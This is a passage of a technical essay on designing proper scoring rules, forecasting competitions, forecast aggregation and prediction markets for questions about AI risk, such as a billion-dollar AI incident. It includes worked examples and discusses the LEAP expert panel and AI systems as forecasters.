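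A penalty equal to the squared error makes the mean her best report, and a penalty equal to the absolute error makes it the median. Other quantiles need a lopsided penalty. For the 95th percentile, charge her 95 cents for every unit by which the damage exceeds her report and 5 cents for every unit by which it falls short. Raising the report slightly saves 95 cents with the probability that damage is higher and costs 5 cents with the probability that it is lower. These balance when the chance of higher damage is 5%. (With her three-point distribution, the answer is $2 billion.)

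No payment formula can elicit the variance by itself. Imagine one forecaster who is certain that damage will be zero and another who is certain that it will be $2 billion. Both have a variance of zero, so a working formula would have to make zero the best report for both. A third forecaster considers the two cases equally likely. Her expected payment for any report is the average of what the other two would expect from that report, so zero is her best report too. But her standard deviation is $1 billion, so her variance is far from zero. The same argument rules out any statistic that can take one value for two distributions and a different value for a mixture of them. In 2008, Nicolas Lambert and colleagues studied the general question of which statistics a sponsor can elicit. *Eliciting Informed Preferences* (Camara, Immorlica and Lucier, 2025) cites their work as an inspiration.

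The sponsor can get round this by asking for two numbers, the mean of the damage and the mean of its square. Both are elicitable, and the variance is the second minus the square of the first. Waghmare and Ziegel also give a single penalty for a reported mean m and variance v together, ln v + (y − m)²/v, where y is the actual damage.

To get the forecaster's whole distribution, the sponsor can use the *continuous ranked probability score*. The distribution implies a probability that damage will stay below $1 million, below $2 million and so on, and the score adds up the Brier penalties at all these thresholds. Because every dollar counts equally, the stretch from $10 billion to $50 billion has forty times the weight of the first billion. The sponsor can correct this by weighting the thresholds. Karger and colleagues advise letting the forecaster choose her own cut-off points rather than giving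 her ready-made ranges. For example, she could name the amounts that she thinks damage has a 50%, 25%, 1% and 0.1% chance of exceeding.

Even this score gives a forecaster little reason to think hard about the most extreme losses. Waghmare and Ziegel cite a proof that for any distribution there is another with a different kind of tail and an expected score arbitrarily close to that of the first. A forecaster who is right about everything up to $50 billion but careless about trillion-dollar losses may therefore expect almost the same score as one who is careful about both.

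A sponsor who asks when the first billion-dollar incident will happen, but stops watching at the end of 2030, may learn only that it hasn't happened yet. According to Waghmare and Ziegel, two popular ways of adapting scoring rules to such cut-off data are improper. A version of the log score does work. It uses the probability density the forecaster gave to the actual date or, if there has been no incident by the end of 2030, the probability she gave to that outcome.

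### Forecasters who dislike risk

So far we have assumed that the forecaster cares only about her average payment. Under the $1,000 Brier rule, a forecaster who believes an event has a 10% chance and reports 10% gets $990 if it doesn't happen and $190 if it does, for an average of $910. If she reports 50%, she gets $750 either way. Liu and Saona (2026), in *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents*, use a similar case to show that a sufficiently risk-averse forecaster will prefer the certain payment.

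If she is less risk-averse, she distorts her report less. Suppose she values money by its square root, so that $400 is worth only twice as much to her as $100. Her best report is then about 16.6%. Risk-averse forecasters generally shade their reports towards 50%, so they overstate the probability of a rare event, and the sponsor could easily mistake this effect of risk aversion for greater concern about AI.

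If the sponsor knew exactly how the forecaster valued money, it could adjust the payments to compensate. For example, if she valued each payment at its square root, the sponsor could pay the square of the Brier payment, so that its value to her would equal the original score. But sponsors seldom know how the people they hire value money.

Paying in lottery tickets avoids the problem. The sponsor calculates 1 − (r − x)² as before, but uses the result as her chance of winning a fixed $1,000 prize in a public draw. If she honestly reports 10%, she has a 99% chance of the prize if there is no incident and a 19% chance if there is one, or 91% overall. Reporting 16.6% would lower that to 90.6%. Since the only possible results are $1,000 and nothing, she prefers the higher chance of winning whatever her attitude to risk.

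The forecaster has to trust the draw and combine the two layers of chance correctly. Experiments can test whether she does. Each forecaster also needs her own draw, because a single prize for the best score in a group would give forecasters new reasons to misreport.

A different payment formula generally can't replace the lottery. Liu and Saona cite a result by Lambert that, for broad classes of attitudes to risk, a scheme with fixed payments for each outcome can generally reveal only whether the forecaster thinks the event more likely than not. For a standard family of risk-averse preferences, they find that, apart from reports of exactly 0 or 1, the only rules that stay proper at every degree of risk aversion either ignore the report or pay a fixed bonus for naming the likelier outcome. Such a bonus would reveal little about the billion-dollar incident, because nearly everyone would name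 the same outcome.

### Making research worth the trouble

A proper rule rewards honesty and, at least to some extent, the work of gathering information. *Eliciting Expertise without Verification* (Kong and Schoenebeck, 2018) proves that under a strictly proper rule, more information never lowers a forecaster's expected score and raises it whenever the information might change her probability. Whether the increase makes the work worthwhile for her depends on the rule.

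Take the earlier forecaster who moved from 10% to 25% on hearing of a near miss, and suppose that she now has to spend $500 worth of her time to find out whether there has been one. On the same figures, there is a 24% chance that she finds one and a 76% chance that she finds nothing and moves down to 5.3%. The value of the research is the average height of the curve G at her new belief, minus its height at 10%. For the Brier score, this equals the average squared change in her probability:

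0.24 × 0.15² + 0.76 × 0.047² ≈ 0.0071.

With a $1,000 unit, she would gain $7 from $500 worth of work. The log score would bring her $33.

The simplest remedy is to increase the payments, since multiplying a strictly proper rule by a positive number leaves it strictly proper. Schoenebeck, Yu and Yu (2021), in *Timely Information from Prediction Markets*, note that this is enough when effort is a yes-or-no choice. Here the Brier unit, and therefore the largest possible payment, would have to be about $70,400, which is large enough to make risk aversion a significant concern.

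Changing the shape of the rule is much cheaper. Suppose a report of 10% or more earns a bonus B if the incident happens, a report below 10% earns B/9 if it doesn't, and she otherwise earns nothing. Without research, either report earns her 0.10B on average. If her research finds a near miss, she reports 10% or more and expects 0.25B. If it finds nothing, she reports below 10% and expects 0.947B/9, or about 0.105B. Her average with research is 0.14B, so the research is worth 0.04B to her, and a bonus of $12,500 covers its $500 cost.

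| Rule | Largest payment needed to cover $500 of research |
|---|---|
| Log score with a floor of 0.01% | $138,000 |
| Brier score | $70,400 |
| Two-sided bet with its kink at 10% | $12,500 |

On the graph, the two-sided bet is two straight lines that meet in a kink at her starting belief, 10%. The kink helps because a convex curve never rises above a straight line joining two of its points. If we replace any convex curve with straight lines from its point at 10% to each of its ends, the new curve is at least as high at every belief that research could lead to, and no higher at her starting belief. Li and colleagues established the best such rule for forecasters who don't mind risk. Liu and Saona extend it to risk-averse forecasters and find that the best payments depend only on the starting probability and the degree of risk aversion, so the sponsor does not need to know how informative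 the research will be.

Risk aversion can raise or lower the amount a forecaster is willing to spend on research. In Liu and Saona's example, the forecaster starts at a probability of 50%, and research moves her to 25% or 75%. If she is neutral about risk, a bet on the likelier outcome makes it worth spending up to 25% of the maximum payment on research. Moderate risk aversion raises this limit to 26.3%, because research also makes her income less uncertain. With extreme risk aversion, the limit falls towards zero.

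Under the two-sided bet, a forecaster who believes the probability is 25% earns the same whether she reports 11% or 90%. The sponsor can fix this by giving the bet a weight of 90% and the Brier score a weight of 10%, since mixing any proper rule with a strictly proper one gives a strictly proper rule. The largest payment then rises to about $13,600. The original bet also pays forecasters who do no research. She expects $1,250 without research and $1,750 with it, so the sponsor pays $1,750 on average for $500 worth of work.

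*Optimal Scoring Rule Design under Partial Knowledge* (2021) considers a sponsor who is unsure what the forecaster's research could reveal, and identifies circumstances in which the quadratic and log rules are best for encouraging that research. In *Learning to Incentivize Information Acquisition* (2023), the sponsor does not know the forecaster's costs either, and finds a good rule by trial over many rounds. This approach would suit a series of monthly questions better than a single payment in 2031. Liu and Saona cite a 2026 result on forecasting an amount, such as damage, when the forecaster can choose how precisely to estimate it. In that result, the best rule pays the whole budget for a report close enough to the truth and nothing otherwise.

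*Optimization of Scoring Rules* (2020) shows that when a sponsor has ten questions, paying a forecaster based on her average score can be far from optimal. If a week of research is likely to produce new information on only one of the ten, only a tenth of the budget depends on her answer to that question. A better rule pays her based on the single question where, given what she reports, her expected score is highest.

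## Rewarding and combining many forecasters

A sponsor will usually want several forecasters to answer the billion-dollar question. It could pay each of them her own proper score, but Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues point out in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (2021) that the organisers of most real forecasting exercises rank forecasters by score and reward only those at the top. One large prize attracts more publicity than many small payments and is simpler to pay out.

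### Why a prize for the best score breaks honesty

Suppose two forecasters compete on one question, and whoever has the better Brier score wins the prize. One of them believes the event has an 80% chance and expects her rival to say 85%. If she reports 80%, she beats the rival only when the event doesn't happen, so she wins with probability 0.2. If she reports 90%, she wins whenever it happens, with probability 0.8. Misreporting her belief worsens her expected Brier score, but the prize depends only on whose score is better.

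The damage is worse with more contestants and a rarer event. Suppose twenty people all believe that the billion-dollar incident has a 10% chance. In one stable pattern, eighteen report 0% and two report 100%. Each of the eighteen then wins with probability 0.9/18, or 5%, and each of the two with probability 0.1/2, also 5%. Nobody gains by switching, and anyone who honestly reported 10% could not win.

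Some contestants choose their forecasts to maximise their chance of a prize. Andrew Landgraf, who won a 2017 contest to predict college basketball results on the data-science competition platform Kaggle, told its interviewers that he had modelled both the games and his competitors' likely entries, then searched for the entry most likely to win a prize. Milder versions of this incentive are common. According to its *About the Forecasting Panel* page, the Social Science Prediction Platform offers panelists $200 for each six months of work and a further $300 to those who finish in the top accuracy tier. The bonus gives a panelist just below that tier a reason to submit riskier forecasts.

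Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues (2024) prove in *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* that the problem need not fade as a contest adds questions, though many organisers believe it does. In their counterexample, one clear favourite knows whether each event has a 10% or a 90% chance, while her rivals know nothing and report 50%. She does better by hedging her reports to 30% and 70%.

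On 32 such questions, a rival who always says 50% collects a Brier penalty of 0.25 × 32 = 8. If the favourite honestly gives the likelier outcome 90%, her penalty is 0.01 each time it happens and 0.81 each time it doesn't, so she loses to the rival if there are ten or more upsets. If she hedges to 70%, the penalties are 0.09 and 0.49, and she still beats the rival with up to twelve upsets. Hedging cuts her chance of losing from about 1 in 1,200 to about 1 in 180,000. That is a very small gain, but the prize gives her no reason to prefer the honest report, so the sponsor's best forecaster may submit forecasts that are 20 points off.

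Monroe and colleagues also find that two contestants will stay roughly honest if each thinks she might win and neither can guess the other's forecasts well. They expect this in contests with a moderate number of questions, where luck gives the weaker forecaster a chance of winning.

### A lottery that keeps forecasters honest

Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest can make honesty strictly best if the reports and outcomes alone determine the winner. There are only finitely many possible winners but infinitely many probabilities to report, so some lies must leave a forecaster's prospects unchanged. They therefore choose the winner by lottery. In their Event Lotteries Forecasting mechanism, or ELF, each of n forecasters wins with probability

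1/n + (1/n) × (her score − the average score of the others),

where the score is any strictly proper rule that stays between 0 and 1, such as 1 − (r − x)². The probabilities always add up to one. Here are the two reports from the earlier example, with the rival at 85%:

| Her report | ELF chance if the event happens | ELF chance if not | ELF chance overall | Chance under a top-score prize |
|---|---|---|---|---|
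| 80% (honest) | 49.1% | 54.1% | 50.1% | 20% |
| 90% | 50.6% | 45.6% | 49.6% | 80% |

Honest reporting now gives the forecaster her best chance of winning, whatever her rival reports, because her own score enters that chance with a fixed weight of 1/n and she can't influence the rest of the formula. Her attitude to risk doesn't matter either, as with payment in lottery tickets. A more obvious lottery, in which each forecaster's chance is her share of the total score, would fail because the total differs between outcomes, which gives forecasters a reason to shift their reports towards the less likely one.

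ELF also gives more accurate forecasters a better chance of winning. Witkowski and colleagues show that, under mild technical conditions, no other honest mechanism picks the better of two forecasters more often on a single question. But with n forecasters, nobody's chance can exceed 2/n, so even a perfect forecaster in a field of 100 wins at most 2% of the time. With several questions, ELF averages each forecaster's chance over all of them. This preserves honesty even when the questions are related, but the 2/n limit still applies.

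ELF's need for a bounded score is a drawback for rare events. With a hundred forecasters and a $1 million prize, someone who believes an event has a 1% chance but reports 0.1% loses 81 cents on average under the Brier score. ELF can't use the unbounded log score, but with the 0.01% floor described earlier, the sponsor could rescale it to between 0 and 1. The same misreport would then cost the forecaster about $15 on average.

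Witkowski and colleagues propose a second mechanism, I-ELF, for sponsors who need to find the best forecaster. It holds a separate lottery on each question and gives the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. Honest reporting is still the best strategy if the questions are independent and forecasters believe they are. The probability of picking the most accurate forecaster approaches one as the number of questions grows.

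But it grows slowly. Suppose a perfect forecaster faces 99 hopeless ones on 100 questions. She has a 2% chance of winning each lottery, so she expects two wins. Each of the others has about a 1% chance per lottery, but with 99 of them, at least one will probably win four or more.

*Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues, 2021) calculates how many more questions the lotteries need. With n forecasters, the many-question version, called ELF, needs a number of questions proportional to n log n, while picking the top scorer would need only log n if everyone were honest. If a sponsor with a hundred forecasters wants to be 95% sure of a winner whose mean squared error is within 0.1 of the best, the paper's formulas guarantee this with about 1,500 questions for the top-score rule, assuming honesty, and about 440,000 for the lotteries.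 These are worst-case guarantees, and fewer questions would often be enough, but few sponsors could write even 1,500 good questions about AI.

Frongillo and colleagues offer a solution for sponsors who can tolerate reports that differ slightly from forecasters' beliefs. They use a family of machine-learning algorithms that choose the winner at random, with each forecaster's chance of winning rising smoothly with their total score. Since a small change in one report barely alters anyone's chances, forecasters have no reason to report something far from what they believe. The number of questions needed is again proportional to log n.

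Independence is hard to assume for AI questions. If twenty questions about 2027 all depend on how fast the models improve, a forecaster who guesses the pace correctly will do well on all of them. If all twenty were copies of one question, no contest could reliably identify the best forecaster. *Forecasting Competitions with Correlated Events* (2023) extends the approximately honest approach to questions that come in related blocks. A sponsor with only a few dozen AI questions should probably give up on finding the best forecaster, use ELF or pay each forecaster directly according to their score, and concentrate on combining the answers.

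### From many forecasts to one

Suppose five honest forecasters give the billion-dollar incident probabilities of 2%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 40%. The combined forecast depends heavily on the method.

| Method | Combined forecast |
|---|---|
| Mean | 15.4% |
| Median | 10% |
| Average of log-odds | 10.3% |
| Mean, with triple weight on the 5% and 10% forecasters | 11.9% |
| Average of log-odds, extremised by 1.5 away from 50% | 3.7% |
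| Average of log-odds, extremised by 1.5 away from 5% | 14.5% |

The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p/(1 − p)). The sponsor converts each forecast to log-odds, averages them and converts the result back to a probability. On this scale, moving from 1% to 2% is about as large a step as moving from 10% to 18%, which suits rare events. But it also gives great influence to anyone who reports a tiny probability. If a sixth forecaster says 0.01%, the mean falls to 12.8% and the median to 7.5%, but the log-odds average drops to 3.4%.

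Weighting forecasters by track record takes a lot of data. Suppose the true probability of each event is 5%, and one forecaster always says 5% while another always says 10%. Their expected Brier scores differ by only 0.0025 per question, and that gap would reach twice its standard error only after about 300 independent questions had resolved. Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023) review quicker signs of skill, including how closely a person's forecasts match other people's and how the person behaves while forecasting.

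*Extremising* means pushing the combined forecast further from its starting point than the average would put it. It corrects for each forecaster having seen only part of the evidence. For the two forecasters who each moved from 10% to 25% after hearing of separate near misses, the right combined answer was 50%. Averaging their log-odds gives 25%, and doubling the distance from 10% on the log-odds scale gives 50%. If both had heard about the same near miss, the right answer would be 25% and the sponsor should not extremise. So the correct factor lies between 1, when the forecasters share all their evidence, and the number of forecasters, when they share none.

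The right adjustment depends just as much on the probability forecasters started from. A common extremising formula pushes forecasts away from 50%, so it always moves forecasts of rare events towards zero. In the table, it lowers 10.3% to 3.7%. But if the forecasters all started at 5% and their evidence moved them up on average, extremising should raise the combined forecast to 14.5%. The sponsor can avoid this mistake by asking each forecaster for her starting probability and what changed it.

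Witkowski and colleagues report that extremised means and log-odds methods consistently beat simple averages in practice. They also cite a 2013 paper by Kenneth Lichtendahl and colleagues, which models forecasters who each have some public and some private evidence. In that model, a simple average of forecasts is more accurate when the forecasters compete for a prize than when they report honestly. Public evidence shapes every honest report, so a simple average gives it too much weight. Competitors exaggerate their private evidence, which partly corrects this. A sponsor with honest reports can make the correction itself, so the finding is a stronger argument against simple averages than for contests that encourage exaggeration.

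A prediction market leaves the combining to traders, whose bets move a price.

### How an expert panel on AI has done

The Forecasting Research Institute started a standing panel on AI, known as LEAP, in June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes its first three surveys. The panel had 339 experts (computer scientists, economists, AI company staff and policy researchers), 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. Each monthly survey has five or six questions. Experts receive about $167 per survey, and the median expert spends 44 minutes on it. Superforecasters receive about $83 and take 90 minutes. The institute also awards prizes for accuracy, based on proper scoring rules, and for well-argued explanations. It keeps the criteria for judging explanations secret so that panelists can't tailor their writing to them.

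The fixed fee addresses the participation constraint better for some groups than for others. Staff of the leading AI companies made up 18% of the people invited but 8% of those who responded. People with ties to effective altruism, a movement with a strong interest in AI risk, made up 14% of invitations and 28% of responses. Reweighting the answers to match the invitation list barely changed the results, but it can't recover what the company staff who didn't respond know if those who did respond know different things.

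Some LEAP questions have no answer that can be checked directly, such as whether AI progress by 2030 has been "rapid". For these, the institute asks what share of the panel will choose that description in 2030. The average expert's answer was 23%, which the institute reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress. The forum writer titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, objected that the expected share is different from the probability. A forecaster who is certain that progress will be borderline might expect 23% of the panel to call it rapid, but see no chance that most of the panel will. The institute corrected its wording but maintained that its main findings stood.

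The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports on a survey from April and May 2026, when panelists expected more from AI than they had nine months earlier. The survey defined artificial general intelligence as a system that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

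The panel's short-run forecasts have so far been too low. In late 2025 the median expert predicted that the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* concludes that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress, and adds that experts and superforecasters had also underestimated progress on three earlier benchmarks. A reader replied that the test had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five of them.

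The spring survey produced a similar near miss. Panelists forecast the longest METR time horizon that any model would reach by the end of 2026, measured at an 80% success rate instead of the usual 50%. The median expert forecast was 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, and more than seven months before the deadline, METR reported 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos.

These misses are all in the same direction, but they are not independent, because a panelist who misjudged the overall pace of AI would be wrong on every benchmark at once. The misses also reveal little about forecasts of damage. In Karger, Kuusela and colleagues' *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), experts disagreed about the economy mainly because they had different views of what highly capable AI would do to it, and much less because they disagreed about how soon such AI would arrive. A sponsor could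 reasonably raise the panel's benchmark forecasts, but it has little basis for adjusting the billion-dollar forecast by the same factor.

The median also hides disagreement among experts. A quarter of them gave more than an 81% chance that AI will solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize Problem in mathematics by 2040, and another quarter gave less than 30%. For questions about amounts, Murphy and colleagues blend all the experts' probability distributions into one. About half of its variance comes from each expert's own uncertainty and half from disagreement between experts. They caution that this blend may not be the most accurate forecast, because combining well-calibrated distributions this way produces a badly calibrated one.

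### AI systems as forecasters

Some of the forecasters a sponsor attracts will be AI systems, or people who rely on them. The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench tests models on questions that nobody can yet answer, so no model can have seen the answers in training. In October 2025 the institute reported a difficulty-adjusted Brier penalty of 0.131 for OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, and 0.101 for GPT-4.5, from early 2025. AI companies have since released much stronger models, so a designer in late 2026 should assume that participants can use models at least as accurate as GPT-4.5.

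Forecasting skill varies by subject. In *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, Karkar and Chopra (2026) gave four models from 2025 the same 150 questions, 25 in each of six subjects. Without access to news, GPT-5 picked the right answer on 84% of the geopolitics questions, 68% of the technology questions and 52% of the sport questions. The models' Brier scores are harder to interpret. GPT-4.1 was right on 88% of the geopolitics questions, yet its Brier score of 0.40 was far worse than the 0.25 it would have got by always saying 50%. Karkar and Chopra asked the models for a "confidence" without specifying whether this meant confidence in the chosen answer or in Yes, which may explain the discrepancy.

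AI changes the designer's problem most by making research cheaper. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, used AI models to write about 52,000 forecasting questions from news articles, then trained a small open model on them. The model has 8 billion parameters and forecast about as well as much larger commercial models. Under the two-sided bet described earlier, the sponsor had to offer a $12,500 bonus to cover $500 of human research. If an AI system can do the same research for $5, a $125 bonus is enough, and the sponsor can afford to ask about every branch of a conditional tree. The savings apply only to research on public evidence. An AI system that relies on the news can't report a near miss that a company has kept quiet, so the sponsor should save its larger payments for people who might know of one.

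Errors also become more correlated. Karkar and Chopra found that news sometimes made the models worse. One model correctly predicted that US tariffs on China would not exceed 150% by the end of June 2025, then changed its answer after reading headlines that an increase was likely. Many systems reading the same headlines could make the same mistake. If 100 forecasters have equally large errors with a correlation of 0.8 between each pair, their average is only as reliable as that of 1.25 independent forecasters.

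Extremising is dangerous when forecasters share the same evidence. Suppose ten copies of a model start at 10%, read about the same near miss and each report 25%. If the sponsor treats the reports as independent evidence, it will triple the odds once for each copy and publish a forecast of 99.98%. It should treat systems built on the same model, or given the same search results, as a single forecaster until their past errors show otherwise.

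AI also makes it easy for one operator to pose as many forecasters. ELF is especially vulnerable because it starts every account with a 1/n chance of the prize. If ten equally good forecasters compete, each has a 10% chance of winning. If one of them opens 90 more accounts and submits the same forecast from each, her chance rises to 91%, whereas no amount of research could have raised it above 20%. A prize for the top score is vulnerable in a different way, because an operator with two accounts can report 0% from one and 100% from the other to guarantee that one of them gets a perfect score.

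The sponsor could make the starting shares proportional to a cash deposit, and compare each score with the deposit-weighted average of all scores. Participants would then gain nothing by splitting a deposit among a hundred accounts that submit the same forecast, and would still do best by reporting honestly. But wealthy participants would have the best chance of winning, and an engineer with useful evidence may not want to tie up her savings. For a small panel, it is simpler to invite named people and check their identities, as LEAP does with its experts. Even then, ten experts may all consult the same model, and the sponsor would be paying all ten for the same opinion. Asking the experts which AI systems they used would at least let the sponsor group forecasts that relied on the same system before combining them all.

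## Running a prediction market on an AI question

In a prediction market, people trade contracts whose value depends on the answer to a question. Suppose a contract pays $1 if the billion-dollar incident happens and nothing otherwise, and its price is 12 cents. A trader who gives the incident a 20% chance expects to make 8 cents by buying the contract, and one who gives it a 5% chance expects to make 7 cents by selling. Buying pushes the price up and selling pushes it down until nobody wants to trade. Chen and Pennock (2010), in *Designing Markets for Prediction*, describe the resulting price as approximately a consensus forecast.

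The approximation can be poor. Suppose 80 traders believe the probability is 5% and 20 believe it is 30%, and each stakes $100 on whichever side looks profitable. The price settles at 20 cents, where $2,000 buys 10,000 Yes contracts and $8,000 buys the 10,000 matching No contracts. The traders' mean belief is only 10%, and their median is 5%. The economist Charles Manski drew attention to this problem in 2004. If the traders were more cautious, valuing money by its logarithm, the price would be 10%.

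### Why rational traders may refuse to trade

When two people trade in a prediction market, one loses what the other gains, so each should ask why the other is willing to trade. *Rationalizable Trade* gives an example in which two people each receive an envelope of money and may offer to swap. Someone who finds the maximum, $10, won't offer. Someone who finds $9 could gain only by swapping with a person who has $10, and that person won't swap, so she won't offer either. The same reasoning applies to $8 and so on down.

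Milgrom and Stokey (1982) prove a general version of this result in *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge*. In their example, with names I have added, Ann wins $1 from Ben if the answer is Yes and pays him $1 if it is No. Each has partial information about which of five situations they are in.

| Situation | Probability | Chance of Yes | Ann knows it is | Ben knows it is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
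| 1 | 25% | 80% | 1 or 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 20% | 25% | 1 or 2 | 2 or 3 |
| 3 | 10% | 50% | 3 or 4 | 2 or 3 |
| 4 | 20% | 75% | 3 or 4 | 4 or 5 |
| 5 | 25% | 20% | 5 | 4 or 5 |

Suppose they are in situation 3. Ann gives Yes a two-thirds chance based on her own evidence, and Ben gives No a two-thirds chance based on his. Each expects to win 33 cents, so they bet if they think no further.

But Ben would refuse in situation 1. So when Ann knows the situation is 1 or 2, she would infer from his acceptance that it is 2, where Yes has only a 25% chance, and she refuses. Ann would also refuse in situation 5, so when Ben knows the situation is 4 or 5, he would infer from her acceptance that it is 4, and he refuses. They might both accept only in situation 3, where the odds are even, and if they dislike risk even slightly, they won't bet there either.

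The theorem assumes that traders agree on how to interpret new evidence and have already made every trade they thought worthwhile before it arrived. They can start from different probabilities, so people who disagree about AI risk might bet on that disagreement once. But an engineer who later hears of a near miss would find nobody willing to trade with her. Milgrom and Stokey show that the price can still move without any trade, and that the change reflects the new information. If the price goes from 10 to 25 cents, the new evidence has tripled the odds, whatever the traders believed at first.

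Real markets attract trades because some people enjoy betting, want insurance or overrate their own judgement. A sponsor can also attract trades by subsidising the market, so that informed traders as a group can expect to make money.

### From the log score to a market

The economist Robin Hanson's market scoring rule provides this subsidy. The market always displays a probability, and anyone may replace it with her own. When the question resolves, she receives the score her probability earned and pays the score of the one she replaced. Hanson notes in *Combinatorial Information Market Design* (2003) that the rule works as a simple scoring rule when few people take part and as an automated market maker when many do.

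Take the log score and multiply it by b dollars. A trader who moves the probability from p to r receives

b ln(r/p) if the answer is Yes, and b ln((1 − r)/(1 − p)) if it is No.

She can't change p, so if she trades only once, she does best by setting r to her true belief, as with the ordinary log score.

The sponsor can produce the same payments by selling shares that pay $1 if the answer is Yes. If she buys s shares for a total of c dollars, she ends up with s − c after a Yes and −c after a No. Setting these equal to the two payments above gives

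c = b ln((1 − p)/(1 − r)) and s = b [ln(r/(1 − r)) − ln(p/(1 − p))].

The number of shares is b times the change in log-odds. If the market opens at 50% and traders have bought y Yes shares and n No shares in total, the price of Yes is

e^(y/b) / (e^(y/b) + e^(n/b)).

Under the *logarithmic market scoring rule*, the sponsor charges each trader the amount by which her trade increases the cost function C = b ln(e^(y/b) + e^(n/b)).

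Suppose b is $100. To move the price from 50% to 80%, a trader buys 100 ln 4 = 138.63 Yes shares for 100 ln 2.5 = $91.63. She gains $47.00 if the answer is Yes and loses $91.63 if it is No. If she believes Yes is 80% likely, she expects to make about $19.

A second trader thinks 80% is too high and moves the price to 60%. He loses $28.8 if the answer is Yes and gains $69.3 if it is No. Together, the two traders gain $18.2 on a Yes and lose $22.3 on a No, the same as a single trader who moved the price straight from 50% to 60%, because the intermediate scores cancel. *LOPMM* (2026) derives the sponsor's loss as b × ln(final price / opening price), using the prices of the outcome that occurred. If the market opens at 50%, the loss cannot exceed 100 ln 2 = $69.3, however many people trade.

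The log version is also useful for conditional trees. *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation* (Hanson, 2007) proves that, with three or more outcomes, it is the only version in which a bet on A given B never changes the probability of B. A trader could bet that a $100 million incident in 2027 would make the billion-dollar one more likely, without affecting the price of the smaller incident. At a given b, the maximum expected cost of covering every combination of events is no higher than the cost of covering the events separately. But the number of combinations doubles with each new yes-or-no event, so calculating the prices can become impractical.

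Traders with little money cause another difficulty. Fortnow and Sami (2012), in *Multi-outcome and Multidimensional Market Scoring Rules*, show that with two outcomes, such a trader moves the price as far towards her belief as she can afford. With three or more outcomes, no smooth scoring rule guarantees this, and traders with different beliefs may make the same trade. Fortnow and Sami solve this by having each trader deposit her budget and report it along with her belief.

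### Choosing the liquidity parameter

The sponsor has to choose the liquidity parameter, b. A larger b lets traders earn more for their information and makes the price harder to move, but raises the sponsor's possible loss. Chen and Pennock call the choice "more art than science", though the sponsor can narrow it down with some arithmetic.

The opening price also affects the sponsor's cost. If everyone already believes 10% and the market opens at 50%, the first trader expects to make $37 (with b at $100) for telling the sponsor nothing new. Hanson shows that the sponsor minimises her expected cost by opening at her own belief. If the traders eventually become certain of the answer, a market that opened at 10% costs her $230 after a Yes and $10.50 after a No. At a true probability of 10%, that averages $32.50, compared with $69.30 for a market that opened at 50%. But opening at 10% also raises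 her greatest possible loss from $69.30 to $230.

The sponsor can then work out how large b must be to make research worthwhile. Covering the $500 of research in the earlier near-miss example requires a b of about $15,000, and a market that opens at 10% could then cost the sponsor up to $34,500. If the research costs $5, a b of $150 is enough, and the sponsor can lose at most $345. In either case, the market pays only the first trader who trades on the new information.

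A small b also lets uninformed traders move the price a long way. If the price opens at 10%, a trader who spends $100 on Yes shares moves it to 67% when b is $100, but only to 10.6% when b is $15,000.

*A Utility Framework for Bounded-Loss Market Makers* (2012) proves that, for a given limit on the sponsor's loss, no market maker is the hardest to move at every price. For example, suppose two market makers open at 50% and can lose at most $69.30. Under the log rule, moving the price by one percentage point takes about 4 shares near 50% and 100 near 1%. Under the Brier rule, it takes 5.5 shares at any price. The log rule therefore suits rare events better, because under the Brier rule a few careless purchases could turn a 1% forecast into 5%.

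The sponsor can also let b change. Chen and Pennock describe a version in which b grows as people trade, funded in effect by a small fee on each purchase. *Adaptive Liquidity in Prediction Markets via Online Learning* (2026) studies how a learning algorithm could adjust b.

### When traders wait or bluff

A trader who can choose when to trade, or trade more than once, may do better by not revealing her belief immediately. Whether this helps her depends on how her evidence relates to other people's.

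Suppose two engineers might each hear of a separate near miss, and the two pieces of evidence are independent given the eventual outcome. With the earlier probabilities and a b of $15,000, the first to trade expects to make $501 and the second $456. Each piece of evidence is worth less after the other has come out, so both want to go first. Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, describe this as the class of cases in which standard prediction markets are known to be incentive compatible. (Their own mechanism is for questions whose outcome nobody observes, which a later section covers.)

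Now suppose an incident will happen if and only if criminals have a capable enough model and a widely used program has an unpatched flaw. Each condition has an independent 50% chance. Ann knows about the model, Ben knows about the flaw, and the market opens at 25% with a b of $100. If Ann trades first, she expects to make $21.60. If she waits for Ben, his trade either drops the price to zero or raises it to 50%. In the second case, she knows the answer and makes $69.30, so she expects to make $34.70 on average by waiting. Ben can make the same calculation, so both may wait until just before the market closes. The evidence is *complementary*, because each piece makes the other more valuable.

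AI risk probably involves both kinds of evidence. Near-miss reports from two different companies may be close to independent given the outcome. But a safety researcher's knowledge of what a model can do and a security engineer's knowledge of who can steal it complement each other.

The scoring rule also affects when traders report. Schoenebeck and colleagues give an example in which the probability starts at 2% and traders have independent signals that are each right 80% of the time. Under the quadratic rule, the third report earns the most on average, so a trader who expects to be first will wait. Three positive signals in a row would move the probability from 2% to 7.5%, 25% and 57%, and the quadratic rule pays little for the first step because it is small in percentage points. The log rule doesn't give traders this reason to wait when signals are independent given the outcome.

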